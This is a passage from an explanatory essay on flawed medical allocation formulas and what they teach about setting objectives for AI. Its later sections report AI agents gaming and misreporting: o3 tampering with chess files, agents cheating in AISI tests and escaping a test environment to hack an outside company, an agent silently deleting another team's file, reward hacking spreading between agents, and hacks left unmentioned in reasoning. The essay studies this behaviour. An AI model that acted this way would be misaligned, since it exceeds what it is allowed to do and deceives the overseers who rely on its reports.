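Protest worked within days at Stanford, where residents were colleagues in one building and could see at once who was missing from the list. Transplant candidates are mostly strangers to one another, and each knows only their own wait. Journalism can partly make up for this lack of shared information. The *Financial Times* investigation of the liver score described the same flaw that the patient group had warned about eight years earlier, but it reached people who had never read a consultation response.

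Courts are slow and expensive, but they can make the people who run a formula explain it under oath, which is how two coding errors were found in Arkansas.

### The Arkansas home-care formula

In 2016 Arkansas began using a formula to set the hours of home help for about 8,000 disabled people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously set the hours, according to the Associated Press (2018). State officials said the old system invited favouritism. The formula used about 60 answers from a longer interview to sort people into categories, each with a set number of hours. For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved.

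Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. In court, its lawyer Kevin De Liban asked Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor whose research group had designed the formula, whether he could sort a plaintiff into a category from her assessment. Fries looked at her answers, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation.

The software vendor had installed a version that left out problems related to diabetes. Fries later reported that this had hurt about 19% of the people in the programme, although he considered that version a defensible choice and not an error. The vendor accepted blame for a separate mistake in the coding of cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

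Ordinary appeals had not exposed either problem. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, most of them Legal Aid clients who succeeded on procedural grounds. An appeal is unlikely to uncover a coding error if nobody at the hearing can redo the calculation.

In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred Arkansas from using the formula because officials had not given the public adequate notice, but left them free to adopt it properly. The courts did not rule on whether the formula was accurate, and the coding errors emerged as a by-product of the litigation. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023) reports that a later lawsuit over the programme ended with a $460,000 payment and a promise of improvements for its roughly 11,000 members. Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits,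 Sues State* (2026) announces a challenge to a new assessment algorithm that, the group alleges, cuts home care for many people with developmental disabilities.

### Checking groups at equal scores

An auditor who has outcome data can compare groups at equal scores on a second outcome, one that the score was not built to predict. The outcome should be close to the intended aim, and its measurement should not depend on the same process as the target. For a score that predicts cost, blood pressure readings are better than a count of hospital bills. The auditor divides people into narrow bands by score and compares the groups' average outcomes within each band. With H for the second outcome, R for the score, and A and B for the groups, a score that means the same thing for both satisfies:

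E[H | R, A] = E[H | R, B]

Scores near the cutoff matter most, because small differences there decide who gets help. But a single hospital may not have enough people with those scores for an audit. If 10% of one group and 15% of the other die at the same score, the auditor needs about 680 people from each group near the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

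Treatment can distort the comparison. Narayanan and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals had sent such patients to intensive care, where they did well. The auditor should therefore measure the outcome before anyone receives the scarce resource, or look only at people who did not receive it.

When no second outcome is clearly right, the auditor can train models on several plausible targets and compare each group's share of the people above the cutoff, as Obermeyer's team did with cost and chronic conditions. A large difference shows that the choice of target strongly affects who gets help, but it doesn't show which target is correct.

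### Changing one fact about an invented patient

This check needs only a working copy of the formula. The tester describes a realistic patient, asks doctors which way the score should move if one fact changed, and records their answer before running the formula on both versions of the patient. The order matters because people easily find reasons for a result they have already seen.

| Formula | Change | Sensible result | Actual result |
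|---|---|---|---|
| UK liver score | Add liver cancer | Shorter predicted survival without a transplant | Survival could lengthen |
| Original MELD | Change a man to a woman with the same creatinine | Higher urgency | No change |
| Stanford vaccine list | Delete a resident's location | A query to the department | Zero points, according to a leaked email |
| Arkansas home care | Add pneumonia | The same hours or more | Fewer hours, according to De Liban; Fries denies it |

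The MELD row shows that a score that doesn't change can also be wrong. De Liban and Fries could have settled their disagreement in minutes by running the algorithm on a few invented patients.

The tester should repeat each change on many different patients, since a fact may matter for one and not another, and should include blanks and values just above and below each threshold. Comparing the actual software's scores with some calculated by hand would catch coding errors like those in Arkansas. Impact Pro would probably still have passed, because adding a serious illness would normally raise its prediction, as the tester would expect, and the tester could not tell from the result that the software was predicting costs.

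### Tracking behaviour after launch

Before launch, designers should list every input that someone with a stake in the score can choose or report. For each input, they should record how common each value is at each centre and how people with that value fare, then repeat this every few months. A category that grows quickly while its death rate falls is a warning sign, as it was with balloon pumps. So is a cluster of patients just past a threshold.

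Growth alone doesn't prove gaming, because medical practice also changes. The best comparison is with hospitals that treat the same kind of patients but have nothing to gain, such as those that treat heart failure but don't perform transplants. An inspector also can't tell from counts whether an individual report is true. In Göttingen, an inspector would have had to ask for the dialysis records to find out.

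The designers should also decide in advance which results would lead to a change and who should make it. Researchers had measured the shift in heart treatment by 2020, but the OPTN's board did not approve an amendment until the end of 2023.

### Are such flaws inevitable?

The four researchers who criticised the UK liver score had already made a broader case in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person. The researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. The eight include Impact Pro, as well as a tool that informs decisions about detaining defendants before trial and another that helps decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment.

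They make seven objections, which follow the steps of building and using a model:

- A good prediction need not lead to a good decision, because the people at highest risk may not be the ones whom help would benefit.
- Designers can rarely measure what they care about, so they predict something else.
- The people in the training data differ from the people the model later scores.
- Many outcomes in people's lives are hard to predict by any method.
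- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and technical adjustments can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once.
- Proper explanations and appeals cost money, which eats into the savings that justified the system.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Epic claimed that its hospital tool for detecting sepsis had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study of the tool in use found a much lower AUC of 0.63.

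Wang and colleagues report at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. In their 2023 draft, they called these systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the published 2024 version, they wrote instead that the systems "fail on their own terms".

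The demand that developers go first is persuasive. NHS Blood and Transplant could have answered the patient group in 2015 by calculating the proposed score for some 30-year-olds. The claim that the flaws are inherent is harder to prove from eight systems, which the researchers chose partly for their importance. For Impact Pro, they rate the evidence as partial or circumstantial on five of the seven points, though they blame this mainly on secrecy and a lack of research.

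Most of these flaws are not specific to machine learning. People wrote the heart tiers, the OPO ranking and Stanford's point table by hand, and all three went wrong through poor proxies or gaming. This matters because Wang and colleagues recommend simple categories as one alternative. They praise the broad groups that US states used for COVID-19 vaccines, which the public could understand and debate, and which could honour health workers for the risks they had taken. Stanford's repair supports this recommendation, since it replaced points with three levels of exposure. But the heart tiers are also simple categories, and doctors found them easy to game.

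Critics of the argument reply that the alternative to a formula is another rule or somebody's unrecorded judgement. The UK's previous liver score was also a statistical formula, and the members of the Seattle committee never wrote down how they weighed one life against another. Wang and colleagues accept much of this. They describe human judgement as inconsistent, costly and biased, and they allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. In their essay on the liver score, they found no obvious case against using a formula, because there are many candidates, decisions are urgent and health is more predictable than crime. Their disagreement with defenders of formulas is therefore narrower than their paper's title suggests, and is mostly about who has to show that a rule works, and when.

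### Public participation and its cost in time

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows the development of a formula for allocating kidneys in the United States. According to Narayanan and colleagues' summary, public participation uncovered flaws that the developers had not anticipated and made the result more legitimate. The process also took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place.

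LYFT (life years from transplant), a proposal to rank patients by predicted survival, was rejected. Wang and colleagues give two of the reasons. The score was not accurate enough, with an AUC of only 0.68. It would also have given patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age a better chance of a transplant, which might have discouraged people from looking after their kidneys.

The worry about incentives seems far-fetched, since kidney failure is a terrible thing to accept in exchange for a better place in a queue. The objection about accuracy is more serious, but standards for accuracy vary widely. SOFA did worse than 0.68 in most studies of COVID-19 patients on ventilators, and many states had already built it into their plans.

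Participants also have to be able to change the formula. The UK and heart consultations both produced accurate warnings, but both formulas went ahead with the flaw in place. A requirement to test each specific objection and publish the result would have added weeks or months, not ten years. For a formula that is easy to change, a short consultation followed by a fixed review date is probably better. The lung committee took comments on its blood-type correction for only two weeks, and some type O candidates would have missed a transplant during a longer consultation.

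### Legal duties in 2026

The most direct US duty comes from the 2024 regulation on patient-care algorithms, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Section 1557 forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 92.210* (2024) requires those programmes to make reasonable efforts, first to find any patient-care tool whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The duty also covers paper flowcharts for triage, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

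Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned that the health department's reorganisation and changing priorities had made enforcement uncertain. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), a court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but the rest, including this duty, remains in force.

Because the search starts from a tool's inputs, it can miss the tools that most need attention. A hospital looking for sex among the inputs would have missed the original MELD, which did not include sex and put women at a disadvantage. It would have to examine MELD 3.0, which includes sex to reduce that disadvantage. The search would also miss SOFA, which has no term for race, sex or age. The regulation's general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools, but no one is required to look for them.

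HHS (2026) removed another federal protection in July 2026, when it announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its rules for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect without proof of discriminatory intent. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. Impact Pro fits the kind of case the old provisions covered, since it did not use race and nobody has shown that Optum meant to disadvantage Black patients.

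Hospitals will also learn less from vendors. Since January 2025, certified health-record software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended use, training data, known risks and performance. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a rule of October 2026 that ends this requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports the removal of these "model cards", part of a package the government expects to save $1.55 billion. Most changes take effect 60 days after publication, in late December, and a few on 1 January 2027, according to the text of the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026).

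The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, examine training data for bias and monitor the systems once they are in use, requirements close to the checks described above. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a hand-written point table like Stanford's would probably be exempt even if a hospital used it to triage emergency patients.

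## What carries over to setting goals for AI systems

People who train AI systems also have to replace what they want with something they can measure. A company may want an AI system that writes good software, but training requires a score, such as the share of tests the software passes, and strengthens whatever behaviour raises that score. Some of the medical failures follow from simple mathematics that also applies to AI training.

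### Selecting hard on an imperfect proxy

Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.7 with true need, and both follow a bell curve. Measure each in standard deviations above the population average. A programme selects the fraction q of people with the highest proxy values. If z is the cutoff and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there, the averages among the people selected are:

Proxy: φ(z)/q

Need: 0.7 × φ(z)/q

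| Selected | Average proxy | Average need | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.23 | 0.53 |
| Top 3% | 2.27 | 1.59 | 0.68 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.36 | 1.01 |

People selected by a proxy for need are less in need than their proxy values suggest, and the gap grows as selection gets stricter. Impact Pro automatically identified the top 3%. If the correlation between proxy and need were 0.7, only about a third of the top 3% by proxy would also be in the top 3% by need.

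In this model, stricter selection on the proxy always raises the average need of the people selected, though by less than the designer hoped. That changes if the proxy contains a few very large errors. Suppose one record in 1,000, chosen at random, has a typing error that adds ten to the proxy. The top 3% hardly changes, with an average need of 1.54. But the top 0.1% now consists almost entirely of records with typing errors, so its average need is about zero, the same as in a lottery.

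El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. The random typing errors resemble the weak version. If the errors came from healthy people who had lied on a form, the people selected would be less needy than average, which is closer to the strong version. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence, which is useful because errors in medicine often depend on who the patient is.

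A hospital selects from a few thousand patients, so it may never encounter an error that occurs once in a million cases. Training an AI system searches through far more possible behaviours, and such a search is good at finding rare loopholes that earn very high scores.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise them.

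Regressional failure is the shortfall in the table above. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Impact Pro partly fits, since spending is a noisy guide to illness, but random noise would not have disadvantaged Black patients in particular. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because a statistician can lower the forecast to allow for the imperfect correlation. That corrects expectations but not the ranking, since multiplying everyone's score by 0.7 leaves the order unchanged.

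In an extremal failure, optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. No medical case is a clear example, because an allocation formula chooses among patients who already exist. The closest is SOFA, which predicted mortality less accurately among ventilated COVID-19 patients than in ordinary intensive care, but a virus caused that drop, not anyone's effort to score well.

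Causal failure happens when somebody changes the proxy but this doesn't advance the goal. Giving a balloon pump to a fairly stable heart patient, for example, moved that patient up a tier without making a transplant any more urgent. Adversarial failure happens when people exploit the measure for their own ends. The false dialysis reports in Göttingen are the clearest case, and the heart tiers are another to the extent that doctors chose pumps to raise their patients' priority.

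Stanford's vaccine list and the lung score's blood-type points fit none of the four variants of Goodhart's law. Both were wrong from the first day, before anyone had optimized for them, so a designer who looks only for those variants would miss mistakes like these.

The extremal kind is probably the most worrying for AI systems. *Embedded Agency* warns that it can change a system's behaviour sharply and with little notice as the system gets more powerful, which makes it hard to anticipate from tests of a weaker version.

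### When an objective leaves something out

An objective can also measure some things accurately and ignore others. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) examine when this does lasting damage. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent all of them from increasing indefinitely. The person gives a machine an objective that counts only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes that objective.

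For example, a hospital has 100 nurse-hours a day to divide between care that it measures and care that it doesn't. The value of each kind is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. A scheduling system starts with 20 hours of measured care and gets credit only for measured care.

| Hours of measured care | Hours of unmeasured care | System's score | Value to patients |
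|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Patients benefit at first because the measured care was understaffed. After 50 hours the benefit starts to shrink, and by 100 hours patients are worse off than at the beginning, even though the system's score has risen at every step.

The loss stops at 10 here because unmeasured care can't fall below zero hours. The theorem allows a loss of any size under two conditions. The first is that, for every level u, the states s with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u form a compact set, where U(s) is the value of the state of the world to the person and C(s) ≤ 0 is the limit on what is possible. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one uncounted attribute can fall far enough. Fully optimising the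 objective then lowers the value to the person to u or below, however bad u is and whichever attributes the objective counts. Diminishing returns or rising costs are often enough to meet the first condition.

The theorem also assumes that the machine never stops and the objective never changes. None of the medical formulas works like that. The UK liver score doesn't count years of survival after the fifth, but it can't use them up to gain more of the first five. The worst it can do is rank patients in the wrong order, so the number of livers limits the damage.

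Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the machine leave unchanged everything the objective doesn't count, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. They admit this is hard, because the list of things to protect is long and mostly unknown. The other is to revise the objective regularly so that it counts whatever the person currently cares about most. In the nursing example, a manager who checked often would stop the system at 50 hours.

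Regularly revising the objective guarantees an improvement only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between checks. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it gives up something the objective leaves out only to gain something the objective counts. Without the efficiency assumption, the safest choice in the model is to switch the machine off immediately. Finally, the machine must leave the person able to change the objective, which the model assumes but does not prove.

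### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Programs have exploited carelessly written objectives for years. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. It found this loophole by trial and error in a single game, whereas newer systems can work out a loophole in a task they haven't seen before.

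In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game's files or software in 88% of runs and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to do the same in 36% of 123 runs. Being unable to win fairly encourages cheating, so these rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work.

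The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests it was already running for other reasons. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the exercise. A configuration error had made one task impossible, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to access the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. NIST, the US standards agency, also describes agents that solved test tasks with information they were not supposed to have.

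In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test broke out of a test environment and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

How often models cheat varies greatly. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

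| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent had satisfied the measure it was given, much as an organ procurement organization did when it sent a pancreas to a laboratory.

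Cheating also spreads between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Among those that saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

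Punishing the visible signs of cheating can make cheating harder to see. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, separate from its released models, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the text the model writes while reasoning through a problem. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

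If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, hacks rose from 100 at the start to 126 by the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention its hacks less often, though it comes from one small run.

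### Does understanding the intention help?

Literal proxies arguably matter less as models become more capable, because a system that can identify what people mean should depend less on the exact wording of an instruction. Nothing in Impact Pro represented the hospital's purpose, so the score could only follow spending. A language model, by contrast, can explain that deleting a colleague's file defeats the point of tidying a shared disk. Nearly all the newer models that Zhang and Coston tested also wrote suitable code once the prompt included the purpose.

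Training still rewards a measured score, and a system can understand an intention without acting on it. AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then take it. The Decoder's report on these results describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognising the rules but making exceptions. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which would count against relying on their understanding.

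The reply seems stronger to me on the evidence so far, but the objection is partly right. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Gray Swan's results fit this conclusion, with rates from under 1% to over 60% among models that can all follow a simple instruction. Understanding probably makes a low rate possible, and training determines whether a developer gets one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, which could eventually replace some of the guesswork.

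### Where the comparison breaks down

An allocation formula corresponds to the score used to train an AI system. Neither the liver score nor Impact Pro could act to change the data it used, so the closest medical counterparts to an AI agent are the doctors and organ procurement organizations that gamed the rules. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that specifying rewards is closely related to what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which one party designs incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. The heart tiers and the research pancreases are ordinary examples of that problem. Impact Pro and the UK liver score aren't, because nobody responded to them strategically. An AI developer can learn something from them about choosing a target but hardly anything about how a capable system will react to it.

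Doctors also work under restraints that AI agents may lack. A surgeon who games a waiting list could lose their licence, must face patients, and has colleagues who may object. Even the shift to balloon pumps stayed within what doctors considered acceptable treatment. An AI agent has only the restraints that its training and operators have given it. However, a developer can change a model's training directly, while a transplant network has no such control over surgeons.

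Medical outcomes are unusually easy to check. Deaths are recorded, so researchers could compare SOFA's predictions with who survived. Much of the work companies want from AI has no such record. AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields like safety research, where it is hard to verify that work was done well. A flaw like Impact Pro's could last much longer in those fields, because they might have no equivalent of the blood tests that exposed it.

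Medical allocation involved concealment too, since the reports from Göttingen were false. But it had no counterpart to an AI system that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Developers take this possibility seriously enough that Google's safety report includes a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". The hospital scores gave the same answer for a real patient and an invented one, so a web calculator could expose the age effect in the UK liver score. Testers can't assume that an AI agent will behave the same way in a test as in real use.

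Testing AI is also easier because developers can run the same task thousands of times, change one detail and run it again. The OPTN could launch its heart tiers only once, with real patients, and had to wait years to learn how doctors would respond.

### Testing the lessons

The advice to check the target before the inputs carries over well. Checking whether Impact Pro used race as an input would have found nothing wrong, and inspecting only an AI system's training data could similarly miss that the system is rewarded for passing tests instead of for writing working software. In Vaid's experiments, a third of the agents cheated after a promise to accept whatever passed the visible tests. But a good target guarantees less for AI, because a model may carry a habit from one task to another, whereas a formula ranks people by exactly the quantity it calculates. Vaid gave agents a new problem with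 no record of other agents' work. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Keeping a second outcome out of the objective is also good advice, though it makes selection less accurate than it could be. If the hospital whose proxy has a correlation of 0.7 with need has another equally good measure with unrelated errors, averaging the two raises the correlation to 0.81 and the average need of the top 3% from 1.59 to 1.84. But the hospital then has no independent measure for checking how far its choices fall short.

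A hospital may reasonably accept that trade, because a blood test doesn't learn. The case for holding a measure back is stronger in AI, because a system in training is also trained to satisfy whatever the developer adds to the score. In Google's run, the written reasoning was a useful check until the penalty affected it. Gray Swan protects its results by keeping its test items private, so that they stay out of training data.

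The lesson with the most support in both medicine and AI is to expect behaviour to change. The heart committee relied on death rates from before the tiers existed, and a developer who tests one agent alone would make a similar mistake. Vaid's agents rarely cheated when working alone but usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Tests need to include the rewards, other agents and opportunities that the system will encounter in use. Behaviour can also change sooner in AI than in medicine, because it changes during training, before the system has any users.

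The advice not to rely on human override needs more qualification. Doctors corrected very little of Impact Pro's bias, but people reviewing AI agents have done better when they had time and the full record. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has affected their published results. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if applied.

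That is a reason for some optimism about present systems, although AISI expects review to get harder as models improve. The kind of override also matters. Correcting decisions one at a time is slow and easy to neglect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy depends instead on the power to stop the system. Ward complains that in the cases he followed, a person could switch off each safeguard, so the power to stop the system needs protection from its operators as well as from the system.

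Revision has the best theoretical support of these lessons, because the theorem depends on whether people can change the objective faster than the machine changes the world. The lung committee met that standard when it replaced four numbers within seven months, but the heart committee did not. An AI developer can also revise a reward quickly, but a model that has already learned from the old reward is harder to correct. AISI notes that evaluators reported this kind of cheating more than a year earlier, and thinks it may not be easy to train away reliably.

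Appeal carries over least well. In the medical cases it worked mainly when the person affected knew about the decision and somebody could redo the calculation, as in the Arkansas court case. A team whose file an agent deleted may not know what happened, and no one can recalculate a large model's choice by hand. Complaints could still reveal a pattern, so a way to make them is worth having, but it can't replace monitoring.

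### Language models choosing kidney patients

Researchers have also asked language models to do the allocating themselves, and the idea has drawn practical interest. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation announced work in 2024 on using language models in organ allocation.

Murray and colleagues gave OPTN records of kidney donors and candidates to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. They first asked the models to judge whether kidneys suited candidates, pairing five kidneys with five candidates and repeating every question five times. A match required a compatible blood type, a height difference under 12.5 centimetres and a weight difference under 15 kilograms. With these criteria in the prompt, the models were right in 80% to 88% of trials. Claude never approved an unsuitable match but missed half of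 the suitable ones. A few lines of code would have scored 100%, because the researchers had defined the right answer by these three rules.

The models then ranked 15 compatible candidates for each of 20 kidneys. The researchers shuffled each list three times and ran each order five times, which made 300 rankings per model. They then repeated this without the data on blood type, height and weight. To compare groups, they used Borda scores, a method from voting theory that gives the top candidate 14 points and the last 0. They also asked each model to name a single best candidate.

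When the medical details were missing, GPT-4o and Claude chose women more often than their share of the candidates would predict, while Gemini favoured men. With all the details, the choices were closer to proportional. Equal shares aren't necessarily fair, since one group may have waited longer, and 20 kidneys is a small sample. The shift is more worrying, because every candidate was compatible with the kidney in both versions.

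For one kidney, all three models ranked the same two candidates highest, both from states near the donor. They ranked two people with type AB blood lowest, apparently because those candidates could accept a kidney from almost anyone. The lung score awards blood-type points for the same reason, but its weight for blood type is public, and a committee could correct it when it proved too small. The weights the language models gave to different factors could be seen only in their choices and could vary from one run to the next, with GPT-4o's rankings the least consistent.

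*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people rather than with medical criteria. It tested GPT-4o and several other models from 2024 and 2025, all of which developers have since replaced. In the first experiment, each model answered a set of 14 questions 60 times. Each question described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and the model chose who should get the only kidney.

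When patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models usually agreed with most people. They did worse on dependants, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred the patient with fewer. A second experiment compared the models with 289 people on all 28 pairings of eight patient profiles. People generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, such as when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

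The models' answers also varied far less than people's. On average, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of each model's answers. When the researchers added the option of tossing a coin, people used it across most questions and the models hardly ever did. Dickerson and colleagues worry that a single confident answer hides reasonable disagreement. This concern is fair for an adviser but less so for an allocation rule, which should treat two identical patients the same way. The members of the Seattle committee disagreed freely, and this did not make their choices fairer.

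These human answers are also a doubtful target. Drinking habits and dependants are close to the measures of social worth that the Seattle committee considered, and training a model to match public opinion on them would bring back a practice that bioethicists condemned. The respondents also came mostly from Western, educated and fairly rich populations. Matching their answers would be a clear improvement only if the aim was to do what these respondents wanted.

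Fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples, made the models' decisions more like people's. The researchers used 40 decisions from each of 132 people, training four smaller models on the first 30 and testing them on the last ten. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, went from predicting 58% of the decisions to 77%. The models also learned to toss coins, but more than 60% of their tosses came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had tossed a coin.

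A decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions fitted to the same data, predicted 78% of the choices between two patients. It did at least as well as any of the language models, and a hospital could print it for patients to check.
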